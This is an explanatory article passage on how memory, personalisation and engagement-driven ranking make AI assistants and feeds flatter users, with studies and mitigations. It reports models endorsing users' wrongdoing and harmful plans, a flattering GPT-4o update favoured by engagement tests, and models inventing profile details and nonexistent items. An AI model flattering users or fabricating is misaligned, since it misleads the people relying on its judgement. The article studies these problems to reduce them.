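None of these experiments tested a commercial assistant's memory as customers use it. Only one used real people's histories, and its profiles came from a simple method that may be cruder than the methods companies use.

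### From chat to feed and back

Companies have a commercial reason to personalise. Meta told investors that personalised replies had raised engagement in early tests, but it gave no figures and no measure of accuracy or flattery. An independent study, *PRISM-X* (2026), found a similar link. Participants rated conversations with four models, and they tended to like the conversations they found more engaging and to think these were tailored to them. Tailoring may have made them like a conversation more, or liking a conversation may have led them to assume it was tailored.

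Since December 16, 2025, Meta has also used people's interactions with its AI features to choose posts and ads for them (Meta, 2025). According to MacRumors' *Your Meta AI Chats Will Soon Influence the Ads You See* (2025), this covers both text and voice conversations. Users can adjust their feeds and ad preferences, but they can't opt out of this use of their chats, according to Christy Harris, who works on Meta's privacy policy and is cited in Reporter.gr's *Η Meta θα χρησιμοποιεί τις συνομιλίες των χρηστών με το chatbot της*. The headline of Roytburg (2025) includes an expert's warning, which is a prediction about incentives rather than a finding about Meta AI, that bots designed to keep people talking would come next.

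In June 2026 Meta announced a third source: data from other businesses, such as purchases on their websites. It already used this data to choose ads. Social Media Today's *Meta will use off-site activity to customize feed and AI responses* quotes Meta's plan to use it for the feed and the assistant's answers as well. *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites* (Gangwar, 2026) reports a July start in the United States and several other countries.

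These links can create a feedback loop. The café owner asks Meta AI about his plan, and his feed begins to show videos about people who quit their jobs and succeeded. He watches them because they are encouraging. The platform infers a strong interest in starting a business, the assistant uses that interest in its next answer, and he gets more encouragement. He never hears about the cafés that closed. This can happen even if neither system flatters him much.

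How far this goes depends on how much of the first change comes back. Suppose one chat shifts his feed by some amount, and each full pass through the loop returns a fraction g of the previous shift. The total is

1 + g + g² + … = 1 / (1 − g)

times the first shift. If g is 0.1, the loop adds 11%, which hardly matters. If g is 0.5, it doubles the shift, and if g is 1 or more, the shift keeps growing until something else stops it, such as boredom or a letter from the landlord.

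Neither Meta's announcements nor the studies described here measure this loop. The experiments on memory test single answers or short exchanges, without a feed that reacts to them. Simulated loops, discussed below, can show what happens for a given g, but not what g is on a real platform. Meta could estimate g by disconnecting chats from the feed for a random group of users, then comparing their feeds and the assistant's later answers with those of other users.

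### What to store, use and show

A team can prevent some problems by being selective about what it stores. A nut allergy or a limit of twenty minutes a day affects which answers are right. A note that the user is "convinced that the café will succeed" mostly gives the model an opinion to match. "Left his job in March 2026" is useful, but it needs the date because the user may have a new job by the autumn.

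Retrieving details only when a question seems to need them is safer than putting a profile into every prompt. In PRISK, retrieved chats did less damage than profiles on all three measures. But the usual search looks for text on a similar subject, and the note about the man's job closely matches a question about his café. The search can't determine that the note should affect the advice but not the arithmetic.

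Wang and colleagues had the model consider whether it needed the personal data before it answered. This worked well against needless references, raising Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 16 to 91. It did much less for hidden effects. GPT-5.4 mini's share of useful options included rose only from 39% to 45%, compared with 87% when it had no personal data.

For factual checks, a team can therefore keep the profile out of the first step. The model assesses the café plan without it, and a second step fits the advice and tone to the man's situation without changing the verdict. This takes more time and computation, and it would be dangerous for a question about medicines, where an allergy in the profile can change the right answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also suggest restricting or leaving out profiles when a task calls for correction.

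Users also need to know when memory has influenced an answer. Jain and colleagues propose showing users which stored details the model used for each response and letting them reduce personalisation. The café owner could then ask again without the note about his job. In MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain says there are "many ways to personalize models without making them overly agreeable".

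Deleting information is harder when chats and feeds share data. Meta AI's users can view its memories and remove individual ones. But if the man deletes the note about his job, the platform may still infer the same thing from the videos he watched. Meta also receives data about users' activity from other businesses, and it is withdrawing the setting that let people disconnect this data from their accounts. They can still turn off personalisation based on the data, but Meta will continue to collect it. Platforms should therefore tell users whether deleting a note also removes the conversation it came from and the interests inferred from it.

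## Testing what users see and how it affects them

Teams usually run an A/B test before they keep a new ranker or a retrained assistant, and the number of users it needs depends on the size of the effect. A common rule for the size of each group is

n = 16σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between users and δ is the smallest difference that the team wants to detect. The 16 allows a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one of size δ.

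If the standard deviation of sessions per user equals the mean, detecting a 0.15% change in sessions, the size of Instagram's gain from its new Reels ranker, takes 16 / 0.0015², or about 7.1 million users per group. Detecting a 1% change takes only 160,000. Instagram can run tests of either size, but a company with five million users can't reliably detect a 0.15% change.

### Harms that averages hide

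A very large test can still miss serious harm to a few people. Suppose a new version of an assistant encourages one user in 10,000 in a delusion, and these users then open it twice as often. In a group of 7.1 million, that is about 710 people. Their extra sessions raise the average number of sessions per user by 0.01%, one-fifteenth of the smallest change the test can reliably detect. A team that did notice the rise would probably count it as an improvement.

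The test has enough users to detect such a harm if the team measures it directly. If the harm normally affects one user in 10,000 and the new version raises this to two in 10,000, the same rule gives about 240,000 users per group. But the team would need to know whether each of those users was harmed, which session logs don't show. A survey that 1% of users answer would have to go to about 24 million users per group, and the people in the worst state may be the least likely to reply.

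Breaking the results down by age or type of user helps, but it also produces false alarms. With 20 independent groups and no real effect, the chance that at least one shows a "significant" difference is 64%. A team should therefore decide in advance which groups it is most worried about.

Slow harms are hard to detect in a two-week test. Suppose a change makes everyone open the app 1% more often but also drives away an extra 0.3% of users each month. After two weeks, sessions are up by almost 0.9%. In the fourth month they fall below the old version's level, and the total for the year is 0.8% lower. The company would eventually notice this loss, but if users were worse off and stayed, the session count might never fall.

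Some companies keep a small random group of users on the old version for months to measure such effects. This works less well if the same model is trained on both groups' reactions, because the old version then changes too. Many problems are easier to find by examining the system's output before anyone uses it.

### Checking what a new ranking promotes

An exposure test runs the old and new rankers on the same recorded histories and compares what each puts near the top. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) did this with YouTube's sidebar. It used the desktop viewing histories of 128 US adults, which the media measurement company Nielsen collected in 2021 and 2022. Researchers had replayed these histories through automated accounts and saved the 30 videos that YouTube recommended after each one.

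The team selected 9,848 sessions, from 97 of these people, in which much of the content was about politics or society. Each session contained ten watched videos and 30 candidate videos. Three language models reordered the candidates using a short summary of each video. In one prompt, the team asked the models only to match the person's recent viewing. In the other, it also asked them to broaden the range of topics and views and to move conspiratorial or extreme videos down.

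The table shows the chance that a conspiratorial or extreme video ranked above a randomly chosen other video. It covers only right-leaning sessions because the data contained too few left-leaning ones for reliable results.

| Ranking | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube's own order | 0.48 | Not applicable |
| Similarity of embeddings | 0.68 | Not applicable |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.61 | 0.43 |
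| Qwen3.8 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.50 | 0.24 |

Two of the three language models promoted conspiratorial or extreme videos when their only task was to personalise. The share of such videos in the top five places, with higher places counting more, rose from 20% under YouTube's order to 35%. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same prompt, showed no clear increase. A team therefore can't assume that a result for one model will hold for another.

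The embedding ranking, which uses no prompt or written reasoning, promoted these videos the most. This suggests that the problem comes from matching content closely to a person's history, and language models are only one way to do that. Unlike the embedding ranking, a language model can follow an instruction to rank differently.

With the constraints, the language models lost most of the relevance they had gained. The reordered lists still matched people's recent viewing at least as well as YouTube's order did, but YouTube's order is a weak baseline. It scored no better than chance on similarity to the next video watched, presumably because YouTube optimises for something else. The constraints also did not broaden the range of political views in the top ten beyond what YouTube already offered.

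The labels are the weakest part of the test. GPT-4o mini labelled videos as conspiratorial or extreme, and when the team checked its labels against human judgements, 38% of the videos it flagged were false alarms. The two human annotators agreed only moderately. If the model tends to mistake fiercely partisan videos for extreme ones, part of the increase may be a rise in partisan content, which the rerankers also promoted. The study also measured only the rankings, not whether people would have watched the videos or changed their views.

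### Running the feedback loop in a simulation

An exposure test examines one set of rankings, but a ranking also affects the data for the next round of training. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) simulated five such rounds with films, books and local businesses. In each round, the system recommended to each user as many items as that person had actually consumed in the period. The simulation added these items to the user's history as if the user had chosen them, then retrained the system.

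The researchers tested language models on three tasks: inventing extra training data for new items, writing user profiles, and making recommendations. The errors depended on the task. Compared with the users' real details in the film dataset, the profiles had the occupation wrong for 93% of users, the age for 74% and the gender for 25%. The model labelled many users "film critics", an occupation that doesn't exist in the dataset. A list of films reveals little about someone's occupation, so the model should have left that field blank.

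Both the invented training data and the profiles pushed recommendations towards popular items in all three datasets. The model that made recommendations directly did not, but 4% of the films, 7% of the books and 13% of the businesses it suggested didn't exist, including one called "BistroChili's". Inventing items may have made it look less biased towards popular ones. A prefix tree of valid codes would prevent the model from suggesting items that don't exist, but it wouldn't correct a wrong occupation in a profile.

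Over the five rounds, recommendations generally moved further towards popular items. The errors in the profiles mostly persisted instead of growing. For example, the share of film users whom the model labelled male rose only from 85.9% to 86.8%. This is still a problem, because more training on the system's own output didn't correct the errors.

Park and colleagues also found that users split into two increasingly separate groups. When the language model recommended films, the distance between the groups' average embeddings grew from 3.7 to 9.3. The method exaggerates this growth, because the researchers formed the groups from the final round's data and then traced them back through earlier rounds. But they found little or no split when they applied the same method to a conventional recommender, so the method probably doesn't explain the whole result.

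The simulated users accepted everything the system recommended, which real people don't do. When the researchers replaced half of the recommended items with things people had really chosen, the biases weakened, and the film recommender's recall rose by 24% over the five rounds instead of falling by up to 6%. The results therefore depend heavily on how much of a user's history comes from recommendations. The researchers chose this share, as one has to choose g in the loop between chats and feeds, but a platform could measure it by counting how often people find things through search, subscriptions or friends rather than recommendations.

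### Changing only the user's opinion

A tester can check an assistant for sycophancy by changing only the user's stated opinion and seeing whether the verdict changes. The man with the café plan could ask whether it is ready for the bank, saying in one version that he is confident it is and in another that he doubts it. Suppose the assistant warns him about the loss in 70 of 100 runs when he is confident and in 95 of 100 when he is doubtful. His opinion then changes the warning rate by 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10 points.

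Where no answer is clearly correct, as in a quarrel between friends, a tester can compare the model with itself. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, used posts from AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They gave each model the story twice, once as the user's own and once in a neutral third-person version. Their score can be written as

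S = ½ + (s − h) / 2

where s is the share of stories in which the model blames the user less when the user tells the story, and h is the share in which it blames the user more. A score of 0.5 means no overall shift in the user's favour.

GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56, so its share of softer verdicts was 12 percentage points higher than its share of harsher ones. A model that is softer in 20% of cases and harsher in another 20% scores 0.5, the same as a model that never shifts, so teams should report s and h separately. A good score also applies only to the kind of pressure in the test, and Isley and colleagues warn that their test doesn't show that these models are independent of users' views in general.

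### Comparing assistants with people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, measured how often assistants side with users and how this affects people. The researchers tested 11 models on 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from AmITheAsshole and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as deceiving someone. According to a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the models included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the tests ran from March to August 2025. Newer models may do better.

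On the requests for advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned to do in 39% of cases, and the models' rate was far higher. The Reddit posts all came from people whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time. One poster had left rubbish on a tree branch in a park because there were no bins, and KIOS's *AI's a suck up* quotes an example reply from the models that called this "perfectly reasonable". The models endorsed the harmful actions 47% of the time.

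The article's headline figure is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This seems to be a difference in percentage points, because 49 is the average of the differences for the advice (48), the Reddit posts (51) and the harmful actions (47). A relative increase cannot be calculated for the Reddit posts, where the human rate was zero by design.

The rates for advice and harmful actions also leave out answers that took no explicit position. For the harmful actions, a typical model took a position on only 1,432 of the 6,560 statements. It endorsed nearly half of those, so it explicitly endorsed roughly a tenth of all the statements. The other answers could still be harmful, since helping someone with a plan without questioning it can also count as approval. The preprint reports that models still endorsed actions much more often than people did when the researchers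 counted these answers in different ways.

On the Reddit posts, some of the models' verdicts may reflect a difference in judgement rather than flattery. In Isley and colleagues' study, participants disagreed with the verdict 27% of the time even when both the top Reddit comment and a model had found the poster in the wrong. A model that is too lenient with everyone would therefore do badly when its verdicts are compared with people's, but well when its verdicts on two versions of a story are compared with each other.

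### What flattering answers did to people

Cheng and colleagues measured the effects on users in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being at fault in a conflict and read an answer that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-round chat. Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how these ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, differed between supportive and critical answers.

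| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, answer labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

In messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. These messages are stronger evidence than a rating because participants chose their own words, though they don't show what participants did in real life.

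A friendly tone made no significant difference to either rating, so making an assistant sound less friendly probably wouldn't solve the problem. Labels didn't help either, because people trusted an answer less when they believed it came from an AI, but the answer affected their judgement just as much. One possible explanation for this effect on judgement is that supportive answers mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

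In the live experiment, according to the preprint, the team instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Neither version had to weigh the facts. The difference of 1.04 points therefore combines any effect of flattery with any effect of a chatbot that always blames the user. The experiment had no neutral group to separate the two, because participants often took neutral answers as support. The supportive version was realistic, since it endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial assistants did. The critical version was less realistic, so replacing a flattering assistant with a candid one might have a smaller effect than the experiment found.

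In the live chats, people rated the flattering version's answers 9% higher, said they trusted it more, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. An A/B test based on ratings and return visits could therefore favour the version that made people less willing to apologise, much as OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o seemed to favour the flattering update. Ishtiaque Ahmed, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who wasn't involved in the study, said that AI and social media both create "addictive, personalized feedback loops". People's stated intention to return partly supports this comparison, but the experiments didn't measure addiction or actual return visits.

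The experiments also show that a team can learn a lot from a small test with the right question. Judging by the published margin of error, answers about repairing the relationship had a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. By the rule for A/B tests, a team would then need about 240 people per group to detect the live chat's effect, compared with 7.1 million to detect a 0.15% change in sessions.

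### Effects after the first conversation

Cheng and colleagues measured people's views straight after one interaction, so it is unclear whether the effects fade or build up over repeated conversations. Suppose someone has a similar conversation every week, each one reduces their willingness to apologise by 0.49 points, and a fixed share of the total reduction carries over to the next week. The total reduction levels off at about 0.6 points if that share is 20%, and at about 2.5 points, a very large change on a seven-point scale, if it is 80%.

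Two other results are reasons to follow users for longer than a typical A/B test does. Of the three reward models in Chai's 30-day experiment, the one that produced the longest conversations brought back the fewest users. In the experiment on X, moving people from the chronological to the algorithmic feed changed their political priorities, but moving others in the opposite direction had no comparable effect. This suggests that the algorithmic feed's effects may last after people leave it, though the experiment didn't follow the same people through both changes. Neither result shows how months of flattery affect someone.

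A longer experiment would randomly assign people to a more or a less agreeable assistant and question them again after one, three and six months. Researchers should ask about things that happened, such as whether participants had apologised to someone or asked a friend for advice. They should also question people who have stopped using the assistant. If people who dislike criticism leave the less agreeable assistant, its remaining users will be unusually open to criticism, and comparing only those who stayed will make that assistant look better than it is.

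### When a polite disagreement counts as flattery

Some tests of sycophancy measure tone as well as the verdict. ELEPHANT, a set of tests by some of the same researchers as the *Science* article, counts validation, indirect language and acceptance of the user's framing as signs of social sycophancy. Isley and colleagues object that these are also signs of receptiveness, or showing that one has considered another person's view while remaining willing to disagree. An assistant could tell the café owner, "I can see how much thought you've put into the menu, but this plan loses £3,500." A test that counts validation as sycophancy may penalise this answer, although the verdict is correct and clear.

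To test the objection, the team took Reddit comments that told someone they were in the wrong and had a language model rewrite them more receptively. The verdict stayed the same in 98% of cases, but social sycophancy scores rose sharply. The scores therefore depended on how the comments expressed disagreement.

The researchers then asked 200 people to compare original answers with receptive versions of them. People rated the receptive versions of human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale and thought the person asking would be more likely to listen to them. People who agreed that the person was in the wrong also preferred the receptive versions, so sympathy with that person doesn't explain the result. For answers written by AI models, which were already more receptive, the improvement was only 0.13 points.

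This is good evidence that a tone-based score can mislead, but weaker evidence that receptive answers help people. The participants rated answers to other people's problems and predicted who would listen. The rewriting may also have improved the comments in other ways, such as making them easier to read. People's preference for an answer doesn't show that it is good for them, as the *Science* experiments demonstrate.

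The objection is also weaker against the *Science* article than against ELEPHANT. The *Science* article measured whether a model endorsed what the user had done, so a polite answer that said the user was wrong would not count as an endorsement. Its experiments also changed the verdict itself.

Tone and verdict are still hard to separate in practice. When Isley and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, its score for favouring the user rose from 0.47 to 0.56, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's rose from 0.49 to 0.54. Teams should therefore score verdict and tone separately, and retest the verdict whenever they change the tone.

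### The argument that chatbots moderate opinions

In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times argues that chatbots may have the opposite political effect to social media. The radical left and right are over-represented among people who post on social media, so feeds draw on an unusually extreme set of opinions. In his analysis, all the major chatbots nudged people away from the most extreme positions, though in somewhat different ways. He sees them as moving people towards moderate views closer to those of experts.

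Hvylya reports that the analysis covered 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large US survey. Each chatbot discussed every topic several times with simulated users, half of whom had a political persona based on the beliefs of real Americans. On average, the chatbots still steered hardliners on both sides towards the centre. This is a serious argument against assuming that an assistant will simply tell partisans what they want to hear.

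UnHerd (2026) published a reply that called the analysis "at best, questionable" and disputed the claims that social media is inherently polarising and that chatbots do the reverse. Simulated users can show what a chatbot says to a partisan, but not whether a real partisan would change their mind, lose interest or switch to a more agreeable chatbot. The average could also hide a minority whom the chatbot moves towards the extremes.

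The argument can be right about politics while Cheng and colleagues are right about personal conflicts. A model can draw on expert opinion to answer a question about vaccines or trade, but when a user asks about a quarrel with a sister, it often has only that user's account.

The moderating effect also depends on the chatbot's instructions. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes experiments in which chatbots told to be as persuasive as possible moved people's opinions by about 8 percentage points. Chatbots told to present many facts moved them by almost 11 points, but that instruction reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from roughly 80% to 60%. A company or campaign could use the same ability to move people away from expert opinion.

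A language model that ranks a feed can favour the user's own political side, whereas Burn-Murdoch found a moderating effect in conversation. In an experiment with artificial viewing histories, Ghasemian and colleagues gave the models only videos about a single topic and asked them to personalise the order. For strongly conservative histories about immigration, a strongly conservative video ranked above a video with a different leaning 80–89% of the time. Strongly liberal histories produced the same pattern in reverse. A product that combines a feed with an assistant could therefore moderate someone's views in the chat while showing them more of their own side in the feed, so a team needs to test the two together.

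## Reducing flattery and engagement-seeking

Sorting a feed by time removes the reward for engagement but can make the feed worse in other ways. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed for three months. Time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, while the share of views going to untrustworthy content rose by 70% and 20%, respectively. The ordinary ranking probably kept that share lower because it also includes terms that push such content down. Most platforms therefore keep predicting engagement and add other signals to the score.

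### Adding other signals to the score

These figures come from *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which summarises a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Some of its conclusions rest on company experiments that outsiders can't check.

One signal is a quality score, which is the same for every viewer and might measure how informative or spammy a post is. Another comes from surveys. The platform asks a random sample of users a question such as "Is this post worth your time?", trains a model to predict everyone else's answers, and adds the prediction to the ranking score. Five of the seven platforms already used such surveys.

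The simplest way to combine the two predictions is a weighted average:

mixed score = (1 − w) × engagement + w × value

Take the allotment photo and the provocative claim about cyclists, which scored 0.148 and 0.376 under Twitter's old weights. Suppose users rate the photo's value at 0.8 and the claim's at 0.3. With w = 0.2, the claim still leads by 0.361 to 0.278. With w = 0.4, the photo leads by 0.409 to 0.346. The order reverses when

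w > 0.228 / (0.228 + 0.5) ≈ 0.31

where 0.228 is the gap in engagement and 0.5 is the gap in value.

The effect of a weight of 0.31 depends on the scale of each score. If the team multiplied all engagement scores by ten, ranking by engagement alone would give the same order, but w would have to exceed 0.82 for the photo to win. A team should put both scores on a common scale before choosing w.

Errors in predicting value matter even more. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual survey answers. At that accuracy, a well-calibrated model predicts close to the average for nearly every post, and a true gap of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.02 in its predictions. The photo would then need w above 0.92. A company can therefore truthfully say it ranks by what people value while engagement almost entirely determines its feed.

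The best public evidence for quality scores comes from long experiments. Facebook removed some quality terms, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active than others by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but rose above the comparison group's within three months. In both cases, a test of a few weeks would have favoured the feed that did worse over time.

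Facebook found in a 15-day test that ranking political posts partly by predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey cut views of misinformation by 12%. Several platforms told the workshop that using survey predictions also improved long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

Survey answers depend on the question. "Worth your time" is an easy standard to meet, and people rarely choose anything below four on a five-point scale. A company can also pick a question to suit a decision it has already made. According to former employees, Facebook chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

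Surveys about people's lives come closer to measuring what a team wants to know than surveys about single posts, but changes to ranking typically move the answers by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. By the usual rule for A/B tests, detecting a change of 0.05 standard deviations takes 6,400 completed surveys per group, and detecting 0.01 takes 160,000. Surveys about people's lives are therefore more useful for checking a large change after six months than for choosing between two versions every week.

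### Demoting hostile political posts

A language model can score posts for qualities that likes and shares don't record, such as hostility towards political opponents. The strongest test of this approach is *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). The researchers worked without X's cooperation by having participants install a browser extension. The extension intercepted their feed, sent it to a language model for scoring and reordered it, which added about three seconds when they first opened the feed.

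*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of the study, describes how the model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. The model flagged posts with at least four of the features, and these posts made up 10.6% of what participants normally saw.

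The experiment ran for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign, and 1,256 people completed it. After three days without changes, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for some participants and added more flagged posts for others. Each treatment had its own control group. Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

| Treatment | Participants, including controls | Flagged posts seen | Change in warmth | 95% range |
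|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer flagged posts | 727 | −91% | +2.11 | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| More flagged posts | 529 | +23% | −2.48 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Piccardi and colleagues equate these shifts with about three years of change in American partisan feeling, but this doesn't mean a platform could undo three years of hostility in a week. The researchers measured the effect one day after the experiment, and the ranges show it could be close to zero. Participants with fewer flagged posts also felt about five points less angry (out of 100) while scrolling, but the groups' reports of their emotions over the whole week did not differ significantly.

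A commentary from Science Media Centre Spain contrasts the result with the 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiments, in which a chronological feed had no significant effect on polarisation. The two findings are compatible because a chronological feed changes many things at once and can raise the share of poor content, while this experiment removed one kind of post.

It is unclear how much engagement the platform would lose. The preprint reports no significant effect on sessions, time spent, likes or reposts. According to ScienceBlog, the published study found that participants who saw fewer flagged posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts overall, but reacted to a slightly higher share of what they saw. An experiment of this size could easily miss a 1% or 2% drop in engagement, which would matter a great deal to X.

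The researchers drew on earlier work about threats to democracy to choose the eight features. Few people would defend political violence, but a voter can oppose a bipartisan deal without hating anybody. Requiring four features protects a post that only opposes such a deal, but it also leaves up a post that only calls for violence. If a platform adopted the method, somebody would have to set that threshold and be accountable for it.

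Even an accurate classifier flags many posts wrongly when the posts it is meant to detect are uncommon. Suppose 106 of every 1,000 posts are hostile, and the model catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It demotes 95 hostile posts and 45 harmless ones, so about a third of the demotions are errors. The people who wrote the harmless posts will probably never know that their posts were demoted. A team can find such errors by having people with different political views check a random sample of demoted posts, including posts that quote or condemn hostility.

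### Letting users choose the values

In the experiments in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, users chose the values used to rank posts. The paper's list of 19 values, including caring, tradition, wealth and novelty, comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. GPT-4o rates how strongly a post expresses each value, from 0 to 6, and the user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. The post's score is the sum of its ratings, each multiplied by the user's weight for that value.

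If a user sets caring to 1 and wealth to −0.5, a post rated 5 for caring and 4 for wealth scores 5 − 2 = 3. A post rated 3 for caring and 0 for wealth also scores 3. The system keeps tied posts in the platform's original order.

To check whether the controls worked, the researchers showed people two versions of their own X feed and asked which one followed the chosen values. Guessing would give 50%. In the first experiment, with 141 people and one value at a time, participants were right 76% of the time. In the second, 250 people set the weights themselves and were right 73% of the time if they had changed one value and 62% if they had changed several. The difference was therefore visible but often subtle. Each experiment was a single session, so the results don't show whether anybody would keep using such a feed.

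The team checked GPT-4o's ratings on 4,562 posts that at least four people had rated. On average, GPT-4o was 0.95 points away from the human average, while individual raters were 1.07 points away from the average of the others. This comparison slightly favours the model, because an average that leaves out one rater is less stable. In the example above, a one-point error would be enough to decide which post comes first. *Alexandria* (2025), a similar system with a larger library of values, matched human raters' judgements of whether a value was present 81% of the time on average.

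An average can also hide values that the system handles badly. In the first experiment, people recognised a feed ranked for caring 90% of the time, but recognised one ranked for "respect" (not upsetting others) only 47% of the time. The model may have misread posts about respect, or participants may have understood the word differently.

User control doesn't remove the platform's influence, because someone still has to write the list of values and choose the model that applies it. User control can also narrow a feed if people ask only for values they already hold. The researchers suggest limiting how far a user can raise or lower any one value, which would protect variety by overriding some users' choices.

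### Steering a feed in words

Instagram and Threads let users describe what they want in plain language, so they can make requests that sliders can't express, such as "show me caring posts about politics, but keep the jokes". Bluesky instead lets people subscribe to feeds that others have designed, and tools such as Graze let them build new ones.

Little evidence has been published on written requests, but there is more on other controls. Most platforms at the 2024 workshop said that only a few percent of users used any control apart from following accounts. Defaults have a much larger effect. When Meta let people hide like counts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. Some participants thought that a language model could make controls more attractive by accepting ordinary sentences, while others doubted that people who rarely tap a button would write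 a sentence. Better placement and prompts can help, and one platform raised participation as much as tenfold.

A control that few people use can still improve everyone's feed. Facebook trained a model on taps of the "X" that hides a post, and used it to predict which posts other people would dislike. This raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8–10%. Organised groups can abuse such a signal by hiding or reporting posts they oppose, so platforms limit how much any one user's taps count.

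How the system stores a request determines whether later clicks can override it. Suppose the injured runner writes "no sprint sessions for now", and the platform subtracts 0.2 from the score of every sprint video. A sprint video with an engagement score of 0.10 drops to −0.10, below a calf exercise at 0.12. But she misses sprinting and watches a few sprint videos when friends send them. The ranker raises the video's engagement score to 0.35, so even after the subtraction it scores 0.15 and ranks above the calf exercise, although she never withdrew her request.

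A filter that blocks sprint videos would stay in place whatever she clicked, even after she recovered, unless it had an end date. If her request is just one more entry in a history of thousands of actions, it may have little effect from the start. The request also has to reach retrieval, because reordering can't add calf exercises that were never retrieved.

A platform could measure how long written requests keep affecting a feed by applying them for a random half of the people who make them. It would compare how much unwanted content each half sees after a day, a week and a month, with a separate comparison for people whose clicks contradict their requests. If the difference between the halves disappears within a week for that group, their clicks are overriding their requests.

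### Training answers that other people could accept

For an assistant, the most direct remedy is to change which answers training rewards. This is fairly simple when a fact can settle the matter, as with the café plan's missing rent. It is harder with a quarrel, because there is no correct answer to check against and the assistant hears only one side. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes the other side in training.

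Suppose a man asks whether he was right to announce his sister's pregnancy to the family before she did. The method, PlurPO, works as follows:

1. A frozen copy of the model lists people whom the advice could affect and keeps the three most relevant, perhaps the sister, her partner and their mother.
2. The model in training writes ten answers. It writes some of them from the viewpoint of the people on the list, because otherwise nearly all ten might take the man's side.
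3. The frozen copy classifies each answer as supporting or criticising what he did. It then plays each of the three people, and the man himself, and decides whether that person would accept or veto the answer.
4. Training favours answers that everyone accepts over answers that anyone vetoes.

For an accepted answer a and a vetoed answer b, training minimises

−log σ( β · [ log(π(a) / π_ref(a)) − log(π(b) / π_ref(b)) ] ) − (α / |a|) · log π(a)

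As before, π is the model in training and π_ref is the original. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and |a| is the length of a in tokens. The left term falls as a becomes more likely relative to b. This can happen even if both answers become less likely, as long as b's likelihood drops more, so the right term, with weight α, rewards the model for making a itself more likely.

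PlurPO reduced endorsement of harmful plans from 34.4% to 3.4%. When forum members on Reddit had judged a poster to be in the wrong, the model excused the poster 34.1% of the time, down from 75.0%. On general requests for advice, the gap between the models' and people's endorsement rates shrank from 17.8 to 8.0 percentage points. General ability to follow instructions didn't decline.

As in the *Science* article, the figure for harmful plans excludes answers that took no explicit position. The original Qwen3-8B, the main model tested, took a position on 16% of harmful plans, and the trained version did so on 86%. If Qwen's endorsement rates were close to the published 34.4% and 3.4%, training reduced explicit endorsements from about 5% to 3% of all harmful plans and raised open criticism from about 10% to 83%. Training therefore mainly reduced how often the model avoided taking a position.

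Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried training for neutrality instead, but it didn't work. The model told a man who had cheated on his girlfriend that his feelings were valid.

The method takes a lot of computation. With ten answers and four simulated people, each conflict requires up to 40 decisions, and the team ran the whole procedure three times. But the examples made with the eight-billion-parameter model also worked for training one with 32 billion, so a developer may not have to repeat the procedure at full size. Trained models also sometimes answered as if they were one of the people in the story and described their own hurt feelings, and the team needed an additional round of training to stop this.

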